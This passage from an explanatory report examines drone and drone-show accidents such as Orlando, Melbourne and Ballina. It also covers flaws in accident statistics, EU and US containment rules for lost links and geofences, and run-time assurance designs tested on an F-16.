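For an angle *φ* of 7 degrees, this is about 0.122*r*, so a point 100 metres from the pivot moves about 12 metres. The NTSB found that the show had moved about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Rotation alone would move a point that far if it were 147 metres from the pivot. If the 5-metre error in the centre acted in the same direction, the point would only need to be 106 metres from the pivot.

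The margin between the flight area and the geofence was also wrong. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced its standard margin from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot had not updated the crew's laptop. With the laptop still set to 5 metres, a stray drone could travel 4 metres further towards the audience before the geofence triggered.

The incorrect position mattered more than the margin. If both errors moved the fence directly towards the audience, they brought it 22 metres closer, and the incorrect position accounted for 18 of those metres.

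A narrow margin can also cause needless landings or shutdowns, because a gust can push a healthy drone over the line. The FAA now requires at least 5 feet (1.5 metres) between the flight area and the soft geofence at the Texas site, and more for higher shows. If Sky Elements measured its margin in the same way, its 1-metre standard would be too narrow there.

### One reference for the route and the boundary

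In its preliminary report, the NTSB wrote that the 7-degree misalignment "resulted in the geo hard fence being too close to the audience". The fence must therefore have taken its heading from the same setting as the flight paths, because a fence with its own fixed coordinates would not have moved when the show rotated.

Sharing this setting is convenient because if the crew has to turn a show to suit the site, the fence turns too, and nobody has to redraw it. The fence can still stop a single drone that strays from its path, but it can't detect that the whole show is in the wrong place. If the software rotates and shifts every path point *p* and every fence point *f* together, the distance between them remains |*p* − *f*|. A drone that follows a misplaced path perfectly is therefore as far from the misplaced fence as it would be if both were in the right place, and changing the margin does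 not help.

A fence with its own coordinates might have exposed the error before take-off. A shift of 18 metres could have put part of the planned route outside the fence, and the software could then have rejected the plan. This would depend on the fence's shape, since a route that fits inside a circular fence centred on the pivot stays inside it after any rotation.

A simpler check would be to carry one drone to the spectators' barrier and read its distance from the fence on the laptop. Ordinary satellite positions can be several metres off, but an error of 18 metres would still stand out. This check compares the fence with where the spectators actually are, which can't be done by checking the settings in the show file.

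The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently verifying the show's settings. The company now requires its chief pilot or a second-in-command to verify them before launch, and it allows more time for setup. At the Texas site, the FAA requires a second certified pilot to agree to the final plan, although an approved "Virtual Co-Pilot" process can replace the second pilot for some drones. Any change that could affect the flight or the fences requires a new checklist. But at Ballina, two people checked the coordinates and both missed the error. A second pilot who rereads the numbers on the same laptop may also miss an error, so measuring something on the ground would be a better check.

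Even a correctly placed fence relies on the drone's estimate of its own position. In March 2025 a drone of the same model as those in Orlando climbed out of a swarm of 540 over Durham, England. It reached 196 metres, outside the geofence, and the motors cut out. The drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the area the crew had cleared. The AAIB (2025) reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the position and height estimates, so the software calculated that the drone was descending and added thrust. If the fence used the same height estimate, the error that made the drone climb would also have delayed the shutdown. A fall from 196 metres takes at least 6.3 seconds, so the drone also had a long time to drift.

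### Letting the Orlando show continue

After the collisions, the pilot at Orlando kept watching the remaining drones and let the show run to the end. He told the NTSB that this was the safest course for the audience and the aircraft, given the steps needed to pause the show, the recovery of drones in mid-air and their flight paths. The remaining drones landed without further incident.

Operators have good reasons to hesitate before stopping a swarm. Designers can simulate the planned paths to check for collisions, but testing a way home from every moment of the show is much harder. The drones in Melbourne had no sensors for avoiding each other and flew as little as 1.5 metres apart. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* warns that sending the whole swarm home at once would probably have caused multiple collisions.

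The choice can be put as a comparison. Let *λ* be the risk per minute of continuing, *T* the number of minutes left and *S* the one-off risk of stopping. Stopping is safer when:

*λT* > *S*

Before take-off, *S* is almost zero. It generally rises as the drones spread out, while *T* falls. The best time to stop is therefore early, and the Orlando collisions happened near the start of the show.

The pilot also had reason to underestimate *λ*. He could see that drones had collided, but he did not know that the show was rotated by 7 degrees and was 18 metres too close to the audience, because the operator discovered the rotation only when it reviewed the logs afterwards. The uneventful ending does not prove that he was right, since risky choices often turn out well.

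The FAA has now decided much of this in advance for the Texas site. If five or more drones behave abnormally, the pilot must hold the show and land them. If three drones hit the hard geofence, or two collide and the normal failsafe does not follow, the pilot must land the show immediately. These rules would have required the Orlando pilot to stop. Fixed thresholds spare the pilot a difficult calculation in a few seconds, but they reduce the danger only if the operator has already worked out how to land a swarm safely mid-show.

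### Melbourne: a launch close to the wind limit

The Melbourne show, on 14 July 2023, was to accompany a sports event at the Docklands stadium. The crew had 500 Damoda Newton V2.2 drones, each weighing 725 grams, with a wind limit of 8 metres per second. Thirteen minutes before launch, they measured a wind of 7 metres per second at ground level. The pilot pointed out that the wind was probably stronger at the height where the drones would fly. The copilot replied that they only had to get the show off the ground and over the dock.

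The copilot was the company's chief remote pilot, and so outranked the pilot in the organisation. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes and had refused to move the slot later. The client and the company's new chief executive were waiting to see the show. The last item on the checklist was a question about how confident the pilot was, and the pilot answered "terrified". The copilot said that the wind had died down, and the pilot launched the swarm.

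The crew could have found out how strong the wind was higher up. A month earlier, the operator had updated its wind plan to include the option of sending up a single test drone, but the checklists did not mention this and the pilot did not know about it. The latest control software also showed an estimate of the wind speed in the corner of the screen, but neither the pilot nor the copilot knew that. At least one other pilot at the company did, but there had been no formal training on the new version. When the wind passed the limit, the display did not change and the software gave no sound or other warning. The pilot told the ATSB that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the reading.

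### Why the swarm moved off

The displayed speed reached the limit of 8 metres per second ten seconds after the launch command, and was 9.9 metres per second ten seconds later. The crew had some time before the drones left the launch area.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | Pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:42 | Copilot notices more than 50 position errors |
| 18:31:05 | Pilot warns people nearby that drones might fall on them |
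| 18:31:11 | Swarm starts moving to the show area |
| 18:31:33 | Pilot sees upper drones falling into others |
| 18:31:43 | Command to hover fails because the pilot has not selected any drones |
| 18:31:48 | Second command to hover reaches the connected drones |
| 18:32:30–18:32:50 | Ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The swarm moved off because each drone was following a series of timed waypoints. The sequence continued regardless of the wind speed or the number of errors, unless the pilot intervened.

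The position errors gave the pilot little reason to intervene. A drone more than 0.8 metres from its planned position produced a "T" error, which the software coloured blue, for information only. The pilot was supposed to act only if the distance kept growing. This rule is sensible when one drone is slightly out of place. In Melbourne, 45 drones had errors 15 seconds after the first take-off, and another 78 followed in the next 30 seconds. If each drone had an independent one in 100 chance of being out of position, about five errors would be normal and 45 would be practically impossible. The number of errors was therefore strong evidence of a shared cause, such as wind. The software had pop-up warnings for problems that affected many drones, such as a failed upload, but it showed position errors separately for each drone.

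The operator has since added several go/no-go points to its launch sequence. These would work best if the drones waited for a "go" before moving on. Then, if the pilot was busy, confused or unable to find the right button, the swarm would stay over the launch site. The drones could hover for up to about 26 minutes in normal conditions and the show lasted about ten, so they had enough battery for a short wait.

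Waiting would also have been risky, because the drones were hovering in wind above their limit, close enough for the pilot to worry that they might fall on people. The water was probably a safer place for them to come down. The ATSB does not assess whether the crew could have landed the swarm safely on the dock.

### A hover without enough lift

As the drones moved over the harbour, the displayed wind speed rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second in 40 seconds. The command to hover was then of little use. The manufacturer found that the motors had run at full throttle and that drones had tilted by up to 53 degrees. At that angle, a quadcopter needs thrust of about 1.66 times its weight (1/cos 53°) to hold its height. These drones leaned so far into the wind that they could not stay up, unlike the drone at Poole, which could not fly home because its tilt was limited.

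Most of them sank into the harbour, although the ground station still listed them as hovering when it lost contact. In all, 427 drones went into the water, and divers recovered 236.

The other ways of stopping would also have meant losing drones. Drones ordered to return could have collided, and drones ordered to land would have sunk. But the harbour was closed to boats, so landing there early would mainly have cost the company money. At Orlando the audience was close to the pilot, and a mistake in stopping the show could have injured more people.

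### An exclusion zone that assumed the same wind limit

Unlike the fence at Orlando, the Melbourne geofence was a polygon the pilot had drawn by hand on a map. At least 11 drones crossed it during the accident. A drone that crossed it was supposed to turn back automatically, and its motors would cut out if it stayed outside.

An exclusion zone beyond the fence was meant to keep the public away from falling drones. The operator calculated its width from the drone's top speed and a tailwind of 8 metres per second, which was also the flight's wind limit. When the wind exceeded that limit, the drones became more likely to leave the show area, and the zone was too narrow to contain them. The ATSB calculated that, at the planned height, a wind of 16 metres per second would have required a zone more than 100 metres wide.

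The zone was already too narrow under the operator's own rules, which required a width of 70 metres for a show at a height of 120 metres. The pilot had raised this show to 126 metres to clear a boat's mast. The edge of the show was 62 metres from a public jetty, and the geofence took up part of that space, which left about 47 to 54 metres. The ATSB concluded that the narrow zone had not contributed to the accident but had increased the risk to bystanders.

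The operator could have sized the exclusion zone for a stronger wind than it assumed for the flight, so that the zone offered some protection if the crew misjudged the wind. But Docklands did not have room even for the standard zone, so the company would have had to make the show smaller, fly it lower or find another site.

The ATSB recommended that Damoda add an active wind alert to its software. Damoda replied that this was technically possible and that it was considering the change. The ATSB could not determine whether an alert would have prevented the accident, since the crew would first have had to understand what the alert referred to. The operator now sends up single drones to test the wind before a show.

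The ATSB is now investigating the loss of 89 show drones from a different manufacturer over Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026. No one was injured. The ATSB (2026) lists the accident under both "collision with terrain" and "data link", and expected to finish its investigation by the end of the year.

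## What the drone cases share and what the accident record leaves out

The geofence at Orlando and the home point at Ballina were both in the wrong place, and someone could have found either error before take-off by checking a distance. The table compares these accidents with the others.

| Case | What triggered the safeguard | False assumption | When someone made the error | When someone could have seen it | Check that might have caught it |
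|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballina 2016 | Lost link | The home point was at the beach | While preparing the map | Before take-off | Compare the distance home with the drone's range |
| Mount Disappointment 2016 | Lost link | The command to return would stay in force | While writing the software | During testing | Cut the link in a test climb |
| Staten Island 2017 | Nothing, as DJI had switched the warnings off | No warning meant no restriction | The month before, at DJI | Before take-off | Look up the FAA's restrictions |
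| Brixton 2018 | Strong-wind warning | The drone's current position was home | While writing the software | Over a year earlier, when Aeryon found the error | Install the corrected software |
| Goodwood 2019 | Probably a lost link | The aircraft would come down, or the kill switch would stop it | During design | During testing | Cut the link in a test, and try the kill switch at a distance |
| Poole 2020 | The pilot's button, then a lost link | The drone could outfly the wind | During design, and when fitting the battery | Soon after take-off | Compare the drone's top speed with the wind |
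| Henley 2021 | The pilot's button, then a lost link | The drone had a home point | At take-off | Before take-off | Confirm the home point |
| Melbourne 2023 | The crew's command to hover | The drones could hold their position | When deciding to launch | Before launch | Send up one drone first |
| Orlando 2024 | No reported trigger | The show and its fence were in the right place | During setup | Before take-off | Measure from the audience to the fence |

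Most of these checks compare something in the software with something outside it, such as the wind or the position of the audience. They are easy to name after an accident, but each crew would have had to pick the right one from many possibilities beforehand, often with little time.

The failures had different causes. The drone at Ballina flew north because it had the wrong data. The drone at Poole had the right data but was too slow to get home. The stop device at Goodwood did not work, DJI had disabled its warnings before the Staten Island collision, and the crew at Orlando had put a working fence in the wrong place. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Checking the coordinates, for example, would not have helped at Poole.

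### Specification failure or human error?

Ballina and Orlando are specification failures in the strict sense, because the software followed its settings and the settings were wrong. The climb at Goodwood is another, because it followed from Alauda's design. The Melbourne swarm followed its timed waypoints as designed, but its software had no rule to wait if the wind was too strong. Henley also fits, because Parrot's software allowed a take-off that left the return-to-home function without a destination, although the pilot's inexperience contributed.

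The others are harder to classify. At Poole, a component fault, the loose battery, combined with a return function that relied on the drone being able to fly faster than the wind. Programming errors played a large part at Brixton and Mount Disappointment. Nobody knows whether the Goodwood kill switch broke or failed to receive its signal. Staten Island was mainly misuse, because the pilot deliberately flew far out of sight.

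A sceptic could say that most of these accidents were ordinary human error, since a pilot or crew made a mistake at Ballina, Staten Island, Poole, Henley, Melbourne and Orlando. On this view, better training and checklists would prevent most such accidents, and the idea of specification failure adds little.

One way to test this is to imagine a careful pilot following the manual in each case. That pilot would not have flown out of sight off Staten Island, and would probably have waited for a satellite fix at Henley. But at Ballina, two people did check the coordinates. At Poole, a careful pilot would have secured the battery, but if it had disconnected for another reason, the pilot would still have met a speed restriction that was not in the manual. The aircraft at Goodwood would have climbed after losing its link no matter who was flying it.

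So the sceptic is right about some of the cases, but even in those a designer can often predict the mistake. The FAA's *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, a 2004 review of military drones, concluded that many of the accidents could have been anticipated by analysing the controls and procedures.

### Counting accidents by cause

Researchers who count accidents face the same classification problem. *Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters* (2016) collected events from 19 public sources, including American, Australian and British databases. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* (El Safany and Bromfield, 2025) used AAIB reports. *CHIRP General Aviation Feedback January 2023* (2023), from the drone association ARPAS-UK, gives a figure for British operators based on mandatory reports and AAIB findings.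 The AAIB also quotes research the CAA published in 2019 about owners who had lost a drone.

| Source | Sample | Lost link | Equipment | Human error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Military drones, to 2004 | – | Larger than human error for most types | 21% to 68%, depending on the type |
| *Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents* | 152 civil events, 2006–2015 | Just under a third | 64%, including lost links | Smaller than equipment |
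| El Safany and Bromfield | 64 UK accidents, 2015–2021 | 8% for all communication failures | 34% manufacturing, 14% battery power, 14% automation | 6% |
| ARPAS-UK | UK losses of control, 2021 | – | – | Over 30%, the most reported factor |
| CAA research, quoted by the AAIB | Lost drones, 2019 | Part of the 51% under equipment | 51% for battery, signal and technology | 25% |

The two British figures for human error, 6% and over 30%, cover different years and different sets of reports, but the method of counting probably also contributes to the gap. El Safany and Bromfield treat the first event in an accident as its cause and everything after it as a contributory factor. If a motor fails and the pilot then presses the wrong button, they count the motor failure as the cause. Operator error accounts for 14% of their contributory factors. The first event can also be hard to classify. At Poole,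 a battery disconnected, which one researcher might count as an equipment failure and another as a pilot's mistake.

The 2016 study has a different weakness. Its events came from publicly available reports, and reporting was not mandatory. The study argues that the sample is effectively random because it has about the same ratio of accidents to lesser incidents as airline data, but a sample can match on that ratio and still leave out most lost links or most hobby flights. The study also discusses satellite links, which small consumer drones do not use for control, so its figure for the share of lost links may not apply to them.

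*Flying uncharted skies* (Jackson, Salmon and Read, 2025) maps the network of factors that contributed to Australian drone events instead of assigning each event to one cause. This suits cases like Poole, which had several causes, but the results still depend on which events people report.

### Events that never reach the record

Only two of the 64 accidents in El Safany and Bromfield's AAIB sample, about 3%, involved private flights. Hobby pilots must lose far more drones than that. According to the CAA's research, 26% of drone owners had lost one. If the same share applied to the 106,000 drone operators registered in the UK in August 2020, about 27,600 of them would have lost a drone, while the AAIB sample contains 64 accidents from more than six years. The comparison is rough, since the CAA published its figure to promote a website for finding lost drones, and many of those drones probably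 came down without endangering anyone. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, most losses never led to an AAIB report.

Successful fallbacks are even less likely to appear in the accident record. Under the international definition in the CAA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2026), a missing drone counts as an accident, but one that loses its link and flies home undamaged does not. Pilots can report lesser events, though they have little reason to after a safe landing.

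CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for British aviation, describes an exception in its newsletter *The perils of unintentional BVLOS* (2025; BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"). The app for a DJI Mavic 4 Pro froze midway through a flight with 87 waypoints. The drone stopped and hovered, and the pilot brought it back with the return-to-home button on the controller. The pilot suspected that recording the screen during such a long mission had overloaded the controller. The same mission worked the next day without screen recording. The case is evidence that a separate button can work when the app does not, but it was recorded only because the pilot chose to report it.

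Aviation statistics can also omit injuries. The CAA notes that deaths of people outside an aircraft are "not always reportable" to it. This makes little difference to figures for airline passengers, but everyone a drone can hurt is outside the aircraft. CHIRP's *Automated flight programmes need extra planning* (2026) describes a cyclist whose helmet was damaged by a drone that was automatically following its owner. CHIRP's advisers thought somebody should have reported the collision to the AAIB, but did not know whether anyone had.

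Even when the AAIB hears about an event, it often does not investigate in depth. Its *Annual Safety Review 2024* (2025) reports that it received 762 notifications across all types of aircraft in 2024 and took no further action on 447 of them. It opened 211 investigations in 2025, but 131 were "record only" (AAIB, 2026). Such entries rest largely on what the pilot reported, and the AAIB warns that it cannot assure their accuracy. One entry describes a DJI Matrice M30 that stopped responding after about ten minutes and turned up on the roof of a house (AAIB, 2025). The entry does not show whether the link failed, the satellite position was wrong or the drone tried to return.

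A short entry can also point to the wrong kind of failure. In November 2024 a DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise, a professional drone, came down during a mapping flight in Surrey. According to the AAIB's entry, which CHIRP reprinted, it behaved erratically and did not respond to the command to return home. Based on the flight logs, CHIRP thought the drone had hit something after the pilot pressed the return-to-home button, probably a power line in the path of its climb. If so, return-to-home worked as its designers intended, and the false assumption was that the air above the drone was clear. A researcher who had only the AAIB's entry would probably have classed this accident as an equipment fault.

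### Logs that end when the link does

CHIRP's *DJI Mini 5 Flyaway* describes a small consumer drone that disappeared near the Angel of the North, a large metal sculpture in the north of England. The last line of the pilot's detailed flight log records that the drone had lost its connection to the controller. DJI examined the log and could not say whether the pilot or the aircraft was at fault.

CHIRP's advisers suggested that the sculpture's metal wings might have blocked the signal. They also thought the drone might have taken off before it had a satellite fix, so that return-to-home did not work properly. The pilot believed the drone had probably landed safely when the battery ran down. The log is not enough to establish what the drone did after the link broke, and therefore whether the fallback worked.

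A drone may keep its own log, but investigators can read it only if someone finds the drone. At Poole, the aircraft's log let the AAIB follow the flight for nearly three minutes after the link broke. At Ballina, only the laptop's records survived. If those records had contained the right home point and a fault on the aircraft had sent it north, investigators might have had no evidence of the cause. The accident record therefore probably underrepresents faults that developed in the air compared with mistakes that people made on the ground.

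Investigators can sometimes make up for missing data with an experiment. In March 2025 a Velos V3, a 25 kg professional helicopter drone, fell and burned during a geofence test in Wales. The manufacturer later disconnected the radio modem on a similar system, and the control values stayed frozen until it restored the connection. On the accident flight the values had changed. The AAIB therefore concluded, in a report reprinted in CHIRP's 2026 newsletter, that interference was more likely than a complete loss of connection. The probable source was a new transponder, a device that broadcasts the aircraft's position.

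### DJI's claim that nobody had died

Investigators often need the manufacturer's help to interpret the logs, and DJI was slow to answer questions about the Poole accident. In December 2021, DJI's European representative told the AAIB that the company had developed further processes for answering sooner.

That June, DJI had also defended the safety of its products in its reply to an AAIB recommendation about supporting investigators. The company estimated that people made tens of millions of drone flights a year. It wrote that nobody anywhere had ever died as a result of one, so the accidental fatality rate was zero, and it called drones "the safest form of aviation the world has ever known".

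If DJI was right about the deaths, that is good evidence that a typical drone flight is very unlikely to kill anyone. But if *n* independent flights have caused no deaths, the risk of a fatal accident per flight could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For 100 million flights, that upper limit is about three fatal accidents per 100 million.

The comparison with other aviation is also weak. According to the CAA, no passenger on a scheduled UK airline has died in an accident for over 35 years, so the same reasoning would give those airlines a fatality rate of zero. A count of deaths leaves out serious injuries, such as those of the boy at Orlando three years later, and cases where people avoided injury by luck, as at Poole, where nobody was on the balcony when the drone hit it.

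A low number of deaths also doesn't show that fallbacks work. Most consumer drones are light and most places they fall are empty, so deaths would be rare even if return-to-home often failed.

### Estimating how often fallbacks fail

A single well-investigated accident can establish that a fallback can fail in a particular way. Estimating how often this happens also requires the number of successes. If *F* fallbacks fail and *S* succeed, the failure rate is:

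*F* / (*F* + *S*)

Accident reports include some failed returns and almost no successful ones, so we can't tell from them how often returns fail. To use an invented number, ten known failures would be 1% of attempts if drones had tried to return 1,000 times, but 0.001% if they had tried a million times.

For the same reason, El Safany and Bromfield's figures cannot show how well emergency measures work. Operators recovered the aircraft in only three of the accidents in the sample, and in about a fifth they had tried return-to-home or a kill switch without success. But when these measures work, they usually prevent an accident, so most successes would be missing from the sample. The study also found that 62% of the accidents involved pilots with less than 20 hours on that type of drone. It recommends a minimum number of flying hours, which may be sensible, but the 62% figure alone cannot show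 that inexperience raises the risk. If such pilots also made 62% of all flights, their accident rate would be no higher than that of other pilots.

To estimate the harm that fallbacks prevent, researchers would also need to know what would have happened without them. Some drones that flew home would otherwise have landed harmlessly in a field. Others might have drifted over a road or regained their link a few seconds later.

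Manufacturers may already have some of the missing numbers. DJI based its estimate of tens of millions of flights on what it called "user experience data". If that data includes lost links, DJI could publish how many there were and how many of the drones returned home. It would have to count flights with no final position separately, because leaving them out would exclude the flyaways from the results.

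## What drone rules now require for lost links and containment

Under European rules for riskier flights, a drone may leave its approved area no more than once in 1,000 flight hours, or once in 10,000 hours where an escape would put more people at risk. Regulators set these limits even though published data does not show how often drones' fallbacks fail. The limits are part of the specific operations risk assessment (SORA), which operators use to apply for permission to fly. SORA's overall target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Most consumer flights do not need this assessment. The current version, SORA 2.5, is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA.

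Under SORA, the operator chooses how the drone responds to a lost link. The response does not have to be return-to-home, but the operator has to show that it meets the safety objectives.

### The planned area and the margins around it

The operator first draws the flight geography, the space where the drone will normally fly. A contingency volume surrounds it. If the drone enters the contingency volume, the crew has to bring it back or land it safely, and return-to-home would be a typical way. If the drone leaves both spaces, which together are called the operational volume, the crew or the equipment must end the flight immediately, and the drone should come down within a strip of land called the ground risk buffer.

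A kill switch therefore belongs at the outer boundary. The UK CAA describes flight termination as an emergency measure, not a contingency measure.

EASA publishes formulas for the size of these margins and works through an example. A quadcopter measuring 1.5 metres across its rotor tips flies at 10 metres per second, up to a height of 100 metres. The width of the contingency volume is:

*S* = 3 + 3 + 1 + *Vt* + *V*²/(2*g* tan *θ*)

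The first three numbers allow for errors in satellite positioning, in holding position and in the map. *V* is the speed, *t* is a reaction time of one second, and *θ* is the tilt when braking, here 45 degrees. The drone travels 10 metres during the reaction time and another 5.1 metres while braking, which bring the width to 22.1 metres. Similar allowances in case the drone climbs raise the top of the operational volume to 113.1 metres.

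The simplest rule for the ground risk buffer makes it as wide as the operational volume is high, plus half the drone's width. That gives 113.9 metres. For a multirotor, the operator may instead calculate how far the drone would travel as it fell from height *H*:

*V*√(2*H*/*g*) + half the drone's width = 48.8 metres

Under the simple rule, the operator has to assess the risk to people up to 136 metres beyond the planned flight area, compared with 71 metres under the second formula. At Goodwood's permitted speed and height, the second formula would have required a buffer of about 55 metres, but the actual buffer was 45.

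The results depend on accurate inputs. If a hidden rule limited the drone's tilt to 15 degrees, as probably happened at Poole, the drone would need 19 metres to brake instead of 5.1, and the contingency volume would be about 14 metres too narrow.

The formula for a falling multirotor also leaves out the wind. EASA's formula for parachutes includes it, because a slow descent gives the wind more time to carry the drone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parachute opens in one second and the drone then descends at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second. The buffer has to be 191 metres wide, almost four times the width the same drone would need without a parachute. Like the exclusion zone in Melbourne, this buffer is too small if the crew flies in wind above the operator's limit.

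### How reliable the containment has to be

SORA has three levels of containment, and the level required depends on the drone's size and speed, how reliably the operation stays under control, and how many people are nearby. For a drone up to one metre across in the lowest risk categories, low containment is enough unless a crowd of at least 40,000 gathers outdoors within a kilometre or the surrounding area is very densely populated.

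| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | Less than once in 1,000 hours, or no probable single failure can cause it | Same as low | Less than once in 10,000 hours, or no remote single failure can cause it |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No separate design rule | No single failure can cause it | Same as medium |
| Proof in the EU | The applicant's declaration | Supporting evidence, such as tests | EASA verifies the design |

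A "probable" failure is one that engineers expect at least once in the life of a single drone. A "remote" failure is unlikely in any one drone's life, but engineers expect it to happen several times across all drones of that type.

Proving these rates by flying takes a long time. After *n* flight hours without an escape, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n* per hour, so an operator would need about 3,000 hours without an escape to support the first figure and 30,000 to support the second. At 20 minutes a flight, 3,000 hours is 9,000 flights. The operator can instead argue from the design that no single failure of the relevant kind could take the drone out of its volume. For low containment, EASA accepts a simple written justification with diagrams. The UK CAA's *COR*, the British version of these requirements, requires evidence that the regulator will assess even at the low level. This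 seems sensible after Goodwood, where the CAA relied on untrue statements from the applicant.

For medium and high containment, a typical solution is a termination system that works independently of the flight controls. A tether is also acceptable. The UK version also allows a monitor that acts when something critical fails, such as the navigation that an ordinary geofence depends on.

A drone could meet the single-failure rule and still fly away because of a specification failure, such as somebody entering the wrong number. EASA defines a failure as an event that stops a part from working as intended, and adds, "Errors may cause failures but are not considered failures." By this definition, neither the home point in the Coral Sea nor the misaligned fence at Orlando was a failure.

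SORA deals with such mistakes through separate objectives for procedures, training and recovery from human error. But in the two lowest of its six risk categories, operators do not have to show that the drone protects against human errors or recovers from them. For medium and high containment, any software whose errors could send the drone beyond the buffer must also be developed to a recognised standard. This requirement covers programmers' mistakes, but not the settings a crew enters on site.

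EASA's method for calculating who a flyaway might put at risk also suits a broken drone better than a working one with bad instructions. It considers the area the drone could reach in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum distance of 5 km, and treats the direction as random. For the helicopter at Ballina, the distance would have been 5 km. But the helicopter had up to 53 minutes of battery life left when its link broke, enough to fly about 48 km at top speed, and it was heading north.

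EU rules may at least lead to more of these planning errors being reported, even when nobody is hurt. According to Unmanned Airspace's *European Union updates incident mandatory reporting mechanism, extending drones and U-space coverage* (2026), a regulation published in July 2026 requires reports of flights planned in a volume that exceeds the operator's authorisation.

### Product rules for consumer drones in Europe

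The EU regulates consumer drones as products instead of asking each pilot for a risk assessment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) divides these drones into classes, mainly by weight. In classes C1 to C3, which cover drones up to 25 kg, a drone must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or to end the flight with less danger to others. Class C0, for drones under 250 grams, has no such requirement, although many manufacturers include return-to-home.

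This rule applies to the drone's design. A drone could satisfy it with a return-to-home function that reliably flies to the stored home point, even if the pilot stored the wrong point.

Classes C1 to C3 also need "geo-awareness", which uses official data to detect that a drone may be about to breach an airspace limit and alerts the pilot. EASA distinguishes this from geofencing, which prevents the drone from entering the airspace. The product rules require only the alert, so DJI's locked zones went further than the law. The drone must also warn the pilot when its positioning is too poor for geo-awareness to work. That warning would cover a missing satellite fix, but not an out-of-date map.

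These rules may become stricter. DroneXL (2026) reported in February that the European Commission was revising the classes, and that its drone security plan called for more geofencing requirements and Remote ID on all drones above 100 grams.

### Part 108 in the United States

In early December 2026, the United States still had no general rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, so operators had to ask the FAA for permission case by case. The FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, in August 2025 and sent the final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) noted that the contents were not yet public. The legal deadline was 7 December, and *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the review was still under way.

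The proposed rule includes permits for smaller, lower-risk operations and certificates for larger ones, though the final rule may differ. According to DLA Piper (2025), operators would have to train their staff, keep detailed records and protect their systems against cyberattacks.

The part of the rules most relevant to containment is conformance monitoring by regulated data services, as described by Drone Industry Review (2025). Such a service compares a drone's position with its flight plan, much as a geofence compares it with a boundary. This requires a correct plan, which the crew at Orlando did not have, and position reports, which the drone must be able to send even after its control link breaks.

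The proposal would also change the right-of-way rules so that, in some airspace, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a drone. But a pilot can't reliably avoid something so small without an electronic warning. The helicopter crew off Staten Island saw the Phantom and still had no time to avoid it. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

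### Run-time assurance

Rules like SORA say what must happen at a boundary but leave the engineering open. Run-time assurance is a common way to build the safeguard, and it has four parts:

1. **A complex controller** flies the aircraft. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. **A monitor** predicts whether the aircraft is about to break a limit.
3. **A simple controller** carries out one well-tested manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.
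4. **A switch** passes control from the complex controller to the simple one when the monitor calls for it.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard, applies this idea to drones. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) summarises the standard's typical response as circling in place or ending the flight.

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that flying a whole route is far more complex than predicting whether the aircraft will be safe in the near future. If so, engineers have less to prove, because they can concentrate their testing on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

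#### Switching early enough

If the monitor waits until the aircraft reaches the limit, it is too late. It has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the aircraft within the limit for the whole manoeuvre and bring it to a state it can maintain. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, the aircraft is still recoverable if:

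min{ *h*_b(*x*(*T*)), min *h*(*x*(*t*)) for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *T* } ≥ 0

Here *x*(*t*) is the predicted state of the aircraft *t* seconds after the simple controller takes over, and *T* is the length of the manoeuvre. The function *h* is negative if the aircraft breaks the limit, and *h*_b is negative if the aircraft is not yet in a state that the simple controller can maintain, such as a steady hover. Both are needed because a drone can stop just inside a fence during the manoeuvre and then drift across it in the wind.

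For a drone flying straight at a fence, the condition becomes a minimum distance:

*d* ≥ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the simple controller takes effect, *a* the braking deceleration and *e* the position error. For a quadcopter that needs 24 metres to stop from 12 metres per second, a delay of half a second and a position error of 3 metres raise the distance to 33 metres.

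If the simple controller cuts the motors instead of braking, the monitor must switch even earlier. Falling from a height of 100 metres, the same drone would travel about 54 metres forward, ignoring air resistance, so the distance rises to about 63 metres. *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) describes a fence that works this way. The drone cuts its own power at the edge of a "critical volume" small enough that the falling drone still lands inside the geofence.

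#### Test results

Singletary and colleagues tested a version of run-time assurance on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the complex controller and tried to break the limits. The simple controller flew a level 180-degree turn. The system blended the two sets of commands rather than switching abruptly between them, giving more weight to the turn as the aircraft got closer to a limit.

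The system completed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot flew at a geofence and then kept trying to roll towards it for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft stayed parallel to the boundary. In another, the aircraft stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.

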